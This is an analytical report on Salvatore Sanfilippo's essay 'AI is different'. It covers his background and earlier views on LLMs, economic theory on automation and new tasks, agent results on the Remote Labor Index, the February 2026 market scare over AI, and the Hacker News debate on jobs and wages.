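# Salvatore Sanfilippo's essay "AI is different" on automation and the economy

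## Who Sanfilippo is, and the debate on automation before the essay

"AI is different" is a five-paragraph essay on artificial intelligence and the economy, which the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo published on his blog on 13 August 2025. He argues that if AI keeps improving, its economic effects may not follow the pattern of earlier technologies, and that investors are wrong to assume they will. He mostly has in mind large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They can then converse, write programs and act as agents. Economists had long argued over whether machines destroy more work than they create, and Sanfilippo joined that debate without naming anyone else in it.

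Programmers know Salvatore Sanfilippo, usually by his pen name "antirez", as the creator of Redis, a database that keeps its data in a computer's working memory so that other programs can read and write it very fast. He built it in 2009, according to *Welcome back to Redis, antirez* (Trollope, 2024), written for the company that now develops it. By the time he handed the project over eleven years later, it had become "extremely popular", as his two successors wrote in *New Governance for Redis* (Gottlieb and Agra, 2020). Programmers also read what he writes about AI. His July 2025 advice on coding with LLMs collected 600 points on Hacker News, a discussion site that many programmers read, according to the copy of the thread on frontpage, and he answered questions in the thread himself. His reports on what LLMs can do with code deserve weight because he tests the models daily on software he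 knows thoroughly, but he is not an economist and does not have the same authority on labour markets.

Sanfilippo stepped down from Redis on 30 June 2020. In January 2026 he wrote that he had left his job to write a novel about AI, a society adapting to automated work, and universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone regardless of income, with no requirement to work. His earlier accounts are broadly compatible with this one but do not centre on automation. In his 2020 farewell post he complained that he had never wanted to be a software maintainer and that the success of Redis was turning him into one. Changelog's *Antirez steps down as Redis maintainer* quotes him as having no plans for the moment. In December 2024 he recalled wanting to write and to spend more time with his family.

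When the novel, *Wohpe*, reached Italian bookshops in 2022, Sanfilippo wrote that it had taken him two years. Cro (2022), in *The First English Review of Wohpe*, describes a first chapter in which a self-driving car with an enormous neural network goes rogue and the world bans strong AI. Twenty years later the climate is collapsing, and humanity suspends the ban because only such a machine might save it. Cro found Sanfilippo "almost weirdly" optimistic about technology. In a July 2026 post, Sanfilippo wrote that he published the book before ChatGPT existed. That is true of the Italian edition, but Apple Books' *Wohpe* (2022) dates the English one to 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

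### What he thought of AI before August 2025

Sanfilippo wrote his first neural network library in 2003. When he returned to Redis in December 2024, he was already using an LLM every day as an editor and coding partner. "AI didn't replace me, AI accelerated me", he wrote in the post announcing his return.

His longer views go back to *LLMs and Programming in the first days of 2024*, which he posted on 2 January of that year. There he attacked the scientists who had dismissed LLMs as machines for regurgitating their training data. The usual name for that dismissal is "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which implies that a language model repeats patterns without understanding them. Sanfilippo later broke the idea into two claims: that the model has no representation of what the prompt means, and none of what it is about to write. He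 thinks the evidence has refuted both. (In "AI is different" the parrots are the investors.)

He was equally critical of the enthusiasts. For the same 2024 post, he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item is probably in a set. A good Bloom filter hashes each item with several largely independent functions. GPT-4 wrote only two, and they were rather similar. When Sanfilippo asked for the hashing function separately, he got a much better answer. He concluded that the model could write a good hashing function but could not recognize that the Bloom filter needed one. He also feared that LLMs would, at least initially, help only people who already had an advantage.

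In *Reasoning models are just LLMs*, published on 9 February 2025, Sanfilippo criticized people who had called LLMs a dead end for reasoning and then, when models could reason, said that these were no longer really LLMs. His main example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released with publicly available parameters. R1 predicts the next piece of text like its predecessors and has no separate module for logic. A variant, R1 Zero, learned to reason about as well without any worked examples from people. DeepSeek had it write out chains of thought and rewarded it for good results. Another group needed only about a thousand examples to get a model to build complex chains of reasoning. Sanfilippo argued that if so little extra training is enough, the model must have acquired most of what it needs while learning to predict text.

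That is a good argument about architecture, but a critic could reply that rewarding a model for right answers is a different kind of training from predicting text, so "just LLMs" describes how R1 is built better than how it learned to reason. The argument also doesn't show how far the method can go. But it does explain why, six months later, Sanfilippo was unwilling to bet on a plateau (a lasting slowdown in AI improvement), since he had watched people announce a limit and then revise it.

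Six weeks later, on 23 March, Sanfilippo published *AI is useless, but it is our best bet for the future*. He called AI "somewhat useless", though he had used it successfully five minutes before he began writing. He meant that, apart from rare cases such as AlphaFold, Google's system for working out how proteins fold, AI had not advanced human knowledge in any fundamental way. He argued that a system as good as the brightest humans would do so, because people could run millions of copies of it and fit centuries of research into decades.

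While answering a question on stage at a conference in Sicily, Sanfilippo had concluded that AI might not be worth having if it stayed roughly where it was, improving just enough "to fire many translators, programmers, drivers, actors". He therefore defended further investment as a bet that AI could lead to cures within five years and perhaps help with the climate in ten or twenty. If it did, he thought, today's "temporary social problems" would be minor by comparison.

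In March, Sanfilippo expected firings even if AI stopped improving, whereas in August he tied the great upheaval to AI that kept improving. His March argument also depends heavily on the job losses being "temporary". Some people lose their work while humanity at large benefits, which is easier to accept if those people soon find other jobs. It is more or less the standard view in economics that they will. Sanfilippo gave no reason for it in March beyond asking governments to pay attention, and by August he had stopped assuming it.

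He still did not think that machines were about to replace people like him. On 29 May, in *Human coders are still better than LLMs*, he described a bug he worked on one afternoon. He was adding a data type to Redis that stores items as points in a graph, where every link must run both ways. A corrupted file could contain a link from A to B with no link back. If Redis then deleted B, A would still point to memory that was no longer valid, and the program could crash. Checking every link the obvious way raised the loading time for 20 million items from 45 seconds to about 90.

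He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, for something faster, and it suggested sorting the links to search them more quickly. Sanfilippo's better idea was to give each link a number that is the same in both directions, then combine all the numbers with XOR, an operation under which any number that occurs twice cancels out. If the total is zero, every link has its partner. Gemini responded that a few stray links might cancel out by accident, so he scrambled the numbers with a hash and a secret random seed, and Gemini then called the scheme sound.

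He concluded that human creativity still had an edge. One bug is thin evidence for that, and it came from a field in which he is among the most experienced people alive. Gemini also did more than the post's title suggests. It explained a weakness that he then fixed, and he admitted that he might not have thought along those lines without a "smart duck" to talk to (programmers sometimes explain a problem to a rubber duck to clarify their own thinking). The story is fairly good evidence of a division of labour in which the person had the ideas and the machine checked them.

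*Coding with LLMs in the summer of 2025 (an update)*, published on 20 July, based its advice on the same division. Sanfilippo wrote that LLMs were "good amplifiers and bad one-man-band workers". Left alone with anything complicated, they produced bloated, fragile programs, so he advised programmers to avoid coding agents, paste code by hand between the terminal and the chat window, and stay in control. He treated nearly all of these judgements as provisional. He said that all this might change tomorrow and would "inevitably" change at some point, and that he would be the first to switch to agents once they did superb work. Twenty-four days later he published "AI is different", which moved from what a programmer should do now to what happens to everyone if the trend continues, a question with its own economic literature.

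### Displacement and new tasks

Most economists accept that machines take over work people used to do, which they call displacement. They are calm about it because other things happen at the same time. The clearest statement of this view is by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019). *Automation and New Tasks* treats the making of any product as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which by itself lowers the demand for labour.

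Two other forces work against it. First, automation makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both create demand for the tasks that people still do. Second, technology creates new tasks that people are hired to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasize these new tasks most. Higher demand can raise the number of jobs, but only new tasks restore the share of the work, and so of the income, that automation took from people.

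In an invented example, a trade employs 100 people, who make 1,000 units a year. A machine takes over 40 percent of the labour in each unit, so 60 people can now make the same 1,000. The price falls and customers buy 1,250 units, which takes 75 people. Whether the trade ends up employing more or fewer than 100 people depends on how many are needed for new tasks, such as maintaining the machines or designing products that nobody could afford before.

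| | Many new tasks | Few new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Displacement | −40 | −40 |
| Higher demand | +15 | +15 |
| New tasks | +30 | +10 |
| Jobs at the end | 105 | 85 |

With 25 new-task jobs, job gains would equal job losses. Higher demand could in principle offset the losses without any new-task jobs, but customers would have to buy two-thirds more than before. The table counts jobs rather than individual workers, so the 30 people who take the new jobs may not include any of the 40 who lost their old ones.

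The size of the saving matters too, and a small saving can be worse for workers than a large one, contrary to what people often assume. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, the price barely falls, the 15 extra jobs never appear, and even the left-hand column ends at 90. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and worry about them more than about brilliant ones. Sanfilippo had a similar worry in March 2025, that AI would be good enough to get translators fired but not good enough to do much else.

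Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, displacement cut the demand for labour in the United States by about half a percent a year, and new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year, and new tasks offset only half of it. These estimates are indirect, because they were inferred from shifts in labour's share of income in each industry rather than from a count of tasks. Still, they suggest that new tasks, which the best-known version of the reassuring theory relies on to offset displacement, had been doing so less fully for thirty years before ChatGPT.

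Optimists more often quote an estimate from *New Frontiers*, a 2024 paper by David Autor and three co-authors, that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs under titles that did not exist in 1940. Autor and his co-authors compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles to see when each title first appeared. Some of the new titles surely describe narrower versions of old occupations. Still, anyone listing the jobs of the future in 1940 would have missed most of them, which is a fair answer to people who expect no new work because they cannot think of any. They also matched the titles to patents and found that new titles tend to appear where inventions add to what workers can produce, an effect they did not find for inventions that simply take over workers' tasks.

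Neither study can establish whether people will get the new tasks next time. People got them in the past because the machines of the time could not do them. A loom, for example, could not learn to repair looms. If the machine in the left-hand column also did 40 percent of the new work, the 30 new jobs would become 18, and the trade would end with 93 people, down from 100.

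## What the essay argues, and how its claims have held up

In "AI is different", antirez begins with his experience as a programmer. He was impressed that AI could find bugs in complex code that a competent reviewer had missed, which would have been science fiction a few years earlier. The rest of the essay is mostly a chain of conditional claims leading to the possible end of the present economic system. He asserts rather little, and readers can easily credit him with predictions he did not make.

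### Forecasts and plateaus

Sanfilippo writes that nobody understands LLMs well and that the leading experts have "failed miserably again and again" to forecast them, some promising too much and others too little. If so, no forecast deserves much confidence, including his own, and he accepts that it is hard to tell what comes next. But he also relies on the trend, arguing that progress was already fast before the Transformer (the 2017 neural network design behind today's LLMs) and that there is no clear sign it will stop. A reader could object that, given the experts' poor record, there is no clear sign it will continue either.

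Sanfilippo calls a plateau "possible and very credible" and says it would probably prompt a massive research effort into the next generation of designs. But in the 1970s, and again at the end of the 1980s, funders withdrew because they were disappointed with AI, and the field slowed for years. He says "at this point", so he may think too much money is now at stake for that to happen again. That seems plausible, though a massive effort can still fail.

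AI progress has not plateaued, so Sanfilippo's claim about a plateau has not been tested directly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, a category that includes R1. Models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. This partly supports Sanfilippo, since a new idea did speed up progress. But researchers found it without the pressure of a long stall, and it was a new way of training rather than a new architecture, as he himself insisted when he wrote about R1.

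### What the Remote Labor Index measures

Everything later in the essay depends on AI becoming "significantly more useful and independent of humans". Scores on a capability index are weak evidence of independence. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring it, because an agent has to finish a whole paid project alone.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the job, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

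The agent gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects where the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's.

| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
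| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 16 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rise over thirteen months is large enough that the 2.5 percent can no longer be taken as proof that Sanfilippo's condition was remote.

The rows are not fully comparable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the July results to both newer models and "stronger agent scaffolding", meaning the software around the model. One addition was a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back for correction, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. US export controls also interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects.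 Even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6 percent, well ahead of every rival at the time.

According to the same report, the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and other models up to $50. If an agent spent the whole $150 on a median-priced project, the client would save only a quarter, before paying anyone to check the result or redo the failures. That would make the agent something like Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies". But the $150 was a ceiling, and AI prices are falling fast.

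The 41.3 percent figure covers only work that a client could describe completely in advance and hand over. Most jobs also include a good deal of other work, so the figure does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming because it is hard to judge in a web browser. AI does comparatively well at back-end programming, so not every exclusion makes AI look more capable.

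This may be why models did so much worse on a different test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he took the Remote Labor Index result as enough to show that the model could do things that had been impossible before, though he noted that its gains on some other benchmarks were minimal. These findings are compatible. AI has become much more independent on self-contained projects, but it does not yet meet the standard expected of an employee.

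### What would follow if AI kept improving

Sanfilippo writes that if AI avoids a plateau for long enough, "this revolution is going to be very unlike the past ones". This is the essay's boldest claim, and he does not argue for it. A few lines later he notes that investors expect AI to create new business opportunities because earlier technologies did, and makes the much weaker objection that "this is not the only possible outcome".

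The weaker claim is hard to dispute, because past booms are evidence about the next one but do not guarantee its outcome. The stronger claim needs a reason why people would not move into new tasks, as they did before. Sanfilippo gives none, and he never says that new jobs will fail to appear.

The essay comes closest to giving a reason for its conclusion in the phrase "independent of humans", which can be read in two ways. If it means that AI can do both the old work and whatever new work comes up, this revolution differs from past ones almost by definition, and the only open question is whether AI will get that far. If it means only that AI can complete a project without help, which is roughly what the Remote Labor Index tests, people could still find plenty to do in deciding which projects are worth commissioning and in work that AI does badly, so this revolution might still follow the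 pattern of past ones. The essay's conclusion follows from the first reading, but the evidence so far mostly concerns the second.

He is more careful in the next paragraph, writing that "we are not there, yet" and that the economic system would face a very hard test if AI could replace a sizable number of workers.

### Share prices and wages

Sanfilippo cited the continued rise in share prices as evidence that investors were behaving like stochastic parrots. But a share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can rise because investors expect a repeat of past booms or because they expect companies to profit from paying far fewer people.

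A hypothetical firm has sales of $100 million a year, spends $60 million on wages and $30 million on everything else, and makes a profit of $10 million. If AI costing $10 million a year replaces half the staff, profit rises to $30 million, so an investor who foresaw mass displacement perfectly would buy the shares. If all the firm's rivals do the same and competition then cuts prices by a fifth, profit returns to $10 million and customers get the benefit, but half the staff have still lost their wages.

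The best argument for Sanfilippo's suspicion of the markets is one he did not make. If firms profit by replacing workers, those workers have less to spend on what firms sell. A single firm can ignore this because few of its former staff were its customers, but firms as a whole cannot.

The $30 million in lost wages still goes to someone, however. In the first case, shareholders get $20 million and the AI supplier gets $10 million. Total spending falls only if they spend or invest less of the money than the workers would have. Rich shareholders probably save more of it, but AI companies are spending heavily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Such spending can support demand for years, but it is less clear whether it could do so indefinitely.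 In February 2026, a piece of financial fiction set off a public argument about that question.

### The scare of February 2026

Software shares were already falling. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that after Anthropic gave Claude new abilities that seemed to threaten companies selling software by subscription, investors took about $2 trillion off their value. This looks very much like one of Sanfilippo's less noticed predictions, that companies might stop paying for services that their own AI "can handle or build from scratch".

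On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In this scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent, according to Fortune's summary (2026). In one example, coding agents let a competent developer build a rival to the delivery company DoorDash in weeks. Dozens of developers do so and pass almost the whole delivery fee on to the drivers, until nobody in the business makes much money.

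The Citrini story also describes the mechanism that Sanfilippo's essay lacks. In it, companies lay people off, their profits and share prices rise, and they put the money into more AI. Output looks strong in the national accounts, but white-collar workers have less to spend, and the consumer economy eventually starts to fail. The preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" and suggests that investors could be right about AI and lose money because of it.

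The next day the Dow Jones index fell by 800 points and IBM's shares by 13 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors also had other reasons to be nervous, including new tariffs that President Trump had just announced.

The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman accepted that AI might disrupt many businesses but not that it would sink the economy. He argued in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that higher productivity lowers prices, so people who keep their incomes can buy more, and their extra spending makes up for what people who lose income no longer spend. He added that he could not think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry had caused a general crisis. Sanfilippo complained about this kind of reasoning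 from past technologies, but Krugman's argument about prices does not depend on precedent.

Krugman allowed one exception. If the people and firms who lose out are deep in debt, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but debt is central to the Citrini scenario, in which well-paid borrowers permanently lose their incomes and the trouble spreads to the $13 trillion mortgage market. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much displaced workers would owe and how quickly they would lose their pay.

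The economist Tyler Cowen made a broader reply, which Lichtenberg reports. Cowen argued that if AI produces a flood of goods and its owners earn billions, prices must be low enough for most people to buy a lot of those goods, since otherwise there would be no revenue. But the revenue could come mainly from companies and rich households, and low prices do not help people with no income. Cowen acknowledged that people might dislike the resulting distribution, which is most of the problem for Sanfilippo, who was thinking about workers.

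Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* made the point most relevant to profits. Output has to match spending of some kind, so investment could make up for lower consumer spending, but investing makes sense only if somebody will eventually consume what it produces. Profits could therefore hold up for a good while after workers' spending falls, as long as owners, governments or investors spend instead. If investment kept growing while the number of customers shrank, share prices would presumably fall at some point.

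Finance specialists were unconvinced that the threat markets were reacting to was real. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would substantially reduce the current stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 10 percent agreed and 29 percent disagreed, according to the center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, thought that large organizations could not possibly change as fast as Citrini imagined. That is a good objection to a date of 2028, but it has less force against Sanfilippo, who wrote that the timing of AI was hard to guess.

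The episode makes his picture of investors look out of date, or at least too simple. Software shares were a third below their recent peak, while the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, just short of a record. Investors had stopped assuming that AI was good for every business and were trying to identify the ones it would hurt, but they had not accepted that it might be bad for the economy as a whole. The fall in software shares shows that investors came to fear companies would replace paid services with their own AI, but it is weaker evidence that customers were cancelling their subscriptions.

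### Commodity or state control

Sanfilippo cannot imagine a few giant companies remaining the only sellers of intelligence. He thinks either AI will become a commodity, which many suppliers sell in much the same form at close to cost, or governments "would do something" about a single industry that dominates all the others.

The first half of this is going well for AI of any given quality. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of such AI is falling 13-fold a year. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best models. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models.

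*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running frontier models, however, becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. List prices show a more modest change. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) read and $50 per million written. Ten weeks later, Anthropic offered the better Fable 5.2 for a fifth less. But harder tasks use more tokens, and the companies have to keep paying to develop the next model.

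Competing AI models look close to a commodity in chat, but much less so in long, difficult work. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Stanford HAI (2026) found four American companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026. Anthropic led the Chinese company DeepSeek by 79 points, which by the usual formula means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests long, difficult work, Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November.

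This suggests an outcome outside Sanfilippo's two options, in which ordinary AI could become nearly free while a handful of companies keep selling the best AI at a high price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy. The few companies selling the best AI could stay profitable for years, competing just enough to keep regulators away.

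Investors are betting on something like this. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, a very strange price for a company selling a commodity at thin margins. Anthropic had reportedly planned to tell investors that it saw a potential of over $30 trillion (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, *Think people hate AI now?*, 2026), which is about what the US economy produces in a year. Sales on that scale would probably have to come largely from money that employers now spend on wages, and at least some investors presumably know this.

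Governments have begun to intervene, though not for the reason Sanfilippo had in mind. The export controls that interrupted the test of Fable 5 restrict who can use a model, not how much of the economy its maker may control. Jackson and colleagues also describe a White House draft for self-regulation by the leading developers, which had stalled by late August 2026. The phrase "would do something" could mean breaking up a dominant AI company, but also taxing it, nationalizing it or deciding that the country needs it to be even bigger.

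### A different economic system

The essay's largest claim comes in its last paragraph and has the least argument behind it. Sanfilippo writes that the future "may reduce the economic prosperity" and push humanity towards a different economic system, perhaps a better one. The first part is puzzling, because machines that can do more of the work ought to increase output. Total prosperity would fall only if spending collapsed, as in the Citrini scenario, or if political conflict damaged the economy. He may mean that most people would be poorer, which could happen while output grew.

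He supports the second part by noting that economic systems which lasted much longer than ours eventually fell to fundamental changes in society and knowledge. That is true, but he is inferring the next upheaval from past ones, a few lines after mocking investors for making the same kind of inference from past booms. His "may" and "maybe" save him from inconsistency, but they leave him claiming very little. He gives no date and doesn't describe the new system, so nothing that happened by December 2026 could count for or against the claim. He also proposes no policy for getting there, not even the universal basic income he later discussed.

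## The debate on Hacker News and X

By 8 September 2025, "AI is different" had drawn 919 comments on Hacker News. Most commenters use pseudonyms and chose to join in, so the thread doesn't measure what programmers in general believed. But some of its arguments are better than the essay's. On X, no reaction to the essay can be traced to a particular post.

### Whether AI could take the new jobs too

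The essay gives no reason to expect this revolution to differ from past ones, but a user called btilly offered one. In the past, btilly argued, people ended up with more and better jobs because it was easier to retrain a person than to build a machine for the new work. AI is the first technology that could learn the new work more easily than people can, so there could be plenty of new tasks and still very little for people to do.

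Another commenter, fraboniface, pointed out that the economist Daniel Susskind had made much the same case in his 2020 book *A World Without Work*. In this version, AI only has to master a new task within a few years of the task appearing. That would make retraining a poor investment, because someone who spends two years learning a new trade that AI masters in three gets only one year of work out of it.

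tomjen3 gave the usual answer that nobody can foresee new jobs, asking whether anyone in 1800 could have predicted sound engineers, film stuntmen or school bus drivers. But btilly never said that the work would run out. School bus drivers are also an awkward example, since several companies are trying to build driverless vehicles.

A user called aurareturn argued that if a product that took 1,000 engineers now takes 100, the other 900 can join nine new companies whose products used to cost too much to develop. A car repair shop, for example, might be able to afford its own software. But mattnewton thought that 300 might find work at three new companies while 600 struggled, and breuleux doubted that software would be as easy to sell as to write. For all 1,000 to stay employed, customers would have to want ten times as much software, which is plausible if the price falls far enough, but not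 guaranteed.

The strongest objection to btilly's premise came from chrisco255, who doubted that AI learns new work easily. Self-driving cars had taken decades and many billions of dollars, yet they still ignored police directing traffic, ran through construction barriers and drove into riots in Los Angeles, where people burned them. Each kind of failure is rare, but there are many kinds, and a person avoids most of them after far less training. The commenter thought other jobs are more complicated than driving and offer less data to learn from.

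In reply, schneems reported seeing three to five driverless cars a day, compared with one every three days a few months earlier, and expected rapid growth now that the technology worked. A commenter who had worked on robotaxis, dongping, remembered solving the problem "block by block, city by city", which suggests slower growth. Another commenter, einarfd, argued that driving is unusual because it happens in real time, and mistakes can kill people before anyone can undo them. I find this more useful than the other two answers.

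Programming is unusual in the opposite way. As bananapub pointed out, compilers and other tools can check code with little effort, and a person usually reads it before anyone runs it. Programmers may therefore overestimate what AI can do in other fields, while people who judge AI by driverless cars may underestimate it.

New jobs raise another difficulty for btilly, because nobody has yet recorded how to do them. The user ip26 suggested that people might keep an advantage for a time in new, niche or undocumented work. But selimnairb noted that a company has to train an AI only once and can then copy it. Even if training the AI costs a thousand times as much as training one person, it is cheaper once a job needs more than a thousand people. On that reasoning, people would lose the large occupations, where most of them work, and keep the small ones.

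### Whether AI was behind the layoffs

The user GoatInGrey asked how anyone knew that AI would disrupt work, and said that whenever they looked into a story about AI replacing employees, the company turned out to have shrinking revenues. Another sceptic, taormina, thought that firms had hired recklessly while borrowing was cheap and were using AI as a flattering excuse. A third user, motorest, countered by citing Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had said that AI would let the company do some jobs with fewer people. The sceptics called this marketing to shareholders. Jassy had also predicted "more people doing other types of jobs", which motorest quoted but did not discuss.

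Shrinking revenue doesn't rule out AI as a cause of layoffs, because a company in trouble has more reason than most to try replacing its staff with AI. Layoff figures also wouldn't include all the damage. LightBug1 expected chief executives to pause hiring and get more out of their existing staff, which would hurt beginners most.

GoatInGrey also complained that the latest Claude models, as of August 2025, could not write a simple web interface without making a mistake. The rise in AI scores on the Remote Labor Index since then has weakened that argument. Another user, forgotTheLast, joked that some people look at f(now) and assume AI will stay like that forever, while others look at f′(now), its rate of improvement, and assume that rate will last forever. Somebody then asked about f″(now), whether the improvement was speeding up or slowing down, which anyone predicting a plateau needs to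 know.

Commenters offered more evidence about writers and translators. A user called keiferski thought that customers would come to value work made without AI, as viewers already did on YouTube. Sanfilippo replied that this was too optimistic. He wrote that translators were already losing work to AI, and that AI was taking over ebook narration and the design of many book and album covers. Another user, evanelias, denied that major publishers and record labels were using AI for their covers. A former writer, jaynetics, said that very few of the writers and none of the proofreaders they had known were still in the industry. Much of that work had been filler and routine correspondence, and its buyers could barely judge its quality. So keiferski may be right about admired writers, but not about most people who once made a modest living from writing.

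### Who answers for mistakes

A commenter called visarga argued that AI can displace human work "but not human accountability", because AI has nothing to lose. In reply, azan_ imagined a choice between an operation by a robot, which costs $5,000 and has a 1 percent death rate, and one by a human surgeon, which costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent death rate. For 1,000 patients, choosing the surgeon would cost $45 million more and lead to 90 more deaths, which hardly anyone would accept just to have a surgeon to sue.

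The example is persuasive partly because azan_ supplies the death rates. Patients often don't know them, so they take some reassurance from knowing that a surgeon could lose a career over a mistake. That reassurance matters less as AI builds up a record. Whoever does the work also doesn't have to be the one held accountable. According to d1sxeyes, British law already makes the vendor of a self-driving car liable for its collisions. A hospital could be liable for a robot in the same way. Some people would still have jobs approving the work and taking the blame, but probably far fewer than used to do the work.

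### What earlier transitions cost

The commenter nine_k pointed out that displaced workers had not simply moved to better jobs, though some commenters wrote as if they had. Skilled weavers did not immediately find work tending mechanical looms, farm workers had to leave for the cities, and the internet pushed out journalists and people who worked on classified advertisements, with no industry ready to employ them all. Marstall replied that the crises were temporary and that people eventually became much better off. Marstall complained about office life but would never want to swap it for farm work, with its aching backs and failed harvests.

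Both views can be right because they consider different people. A "temporary" disruption can easily last the rest of someone's working life, and a great-grandchild's office job did not compensate a weaver who never earned a decent wage again.

A user called kelseyfrog said farming accounted for 55 percent of American jobs in 1850 and 1.2 percent in 2022, a decline that families could partly adapt to by having children choose other work. Kelseyfrog guessed that AI might bring a change of similar size in 20 or 30 years, within a single career. There is little evidence for that guess, but the reasoning is sound, because a faster change affects more people who already have a trade. A user called drooby thought that carpenters, plumbers and other manual workers were probably safe for a couple of decades or more, but 000ooo000 asked what would happen to carpenters' pay when people displaced from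 other jobs crowded into the trade.

### A ceiling on wages

ben_w made the most precise economic argument in the thread, using a hypothetical AI that can do everything a person can but costs more to run than any person earns. Nobody would lose a job to it yet, but its running cost would cap wages, because employers would switch to the AI rather than pay a person more. That cap would fall as the technology improved.

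ben_w illustrated the possible effect with a hypothetical AI that cost $200 a month, the price of OpenAI's most expensive individual subscription at the time. An employee earning $5,000 a month would have to accept $200 for the same output or lose the job. For a 160-hour month, that is $1.25 an hour, far below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. Where the law forbids such pay, the result would be unemployment instead of low wages. If the $200 covered running the AI day and night, it would work about 4.5 times as many hours as the employee, and the most the employee could earn would drop to about $44 a month.

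The argument assumes that the AI can do the whole job as well as a person, without supervision. If checking its work costs $1,000 a month, the wage ceiling is $1,200. The argument also assumes that customers don't care whether a person did the work, which is false of live music and perhaps of nursing, and that employers can get as many AI workers as they want for $200 a month each.

That last assumption fails if computing capacity is scarce. Suppose there are 100 programmers earning $10,000 a month, 100 carers earning $3,000, and enough computers to run 50 AI workers that could do either job. Employers of programmers would bid for the AI workers, pushing the rental price far above the $200 each costs to run. While the price stayed above $3,000, no care home would rent one, so AI would not put a ceiling on carers' pay. Carers could still lose out if 50 unemployed programmers applied for their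 jobs. The owners of the computers would keep most of the difference between $200 and the rental price. With enough computers for all 200 jobs, the price would fall towards $200 and ben_w's ceiling would apply again.

The ceiling could fall quickly. If the cost of such an AI fell 13-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for AI of a given quality, an AI costing $5,000 a month would cost about $385 a year later and $30 the year after that. Cheaper goods might partly make up for lower pay, since $200 buys more when AI makes most things. But ben_w worried that people on very low pay would have to compete for electricity with the machines that had pushed their pay down, and that home solar panels would be one of their few defences.

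A user called m4nu3l thought that mass poverty of this kind was impossible, arguing that if a few people own all the AI and want nothing from anyone else, everyone else can go on trading with one another as they do today and be no poorer. This argument holds only if the others cannot buy from the AI's owners. As grues-dinner pointed out, people will not keep buying wheat from human farmers if AI-grown wheat costs half as much. So AI on sale to everyone could be worse for wages than AI that a few people kept to themselves.

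Land and raw materials are the other weak point. Davidzheng argued that the owners of AI would gradually acquire them all. m4nu3l replied that Americans consumed $761 billion of oil in 2023, in an economy of nearly $28 trillion, and that nobody would sell their only house for a robot. Refusing to sell would protect homeowners but not tenants, whose rent could rise if AI companies wanted the land.

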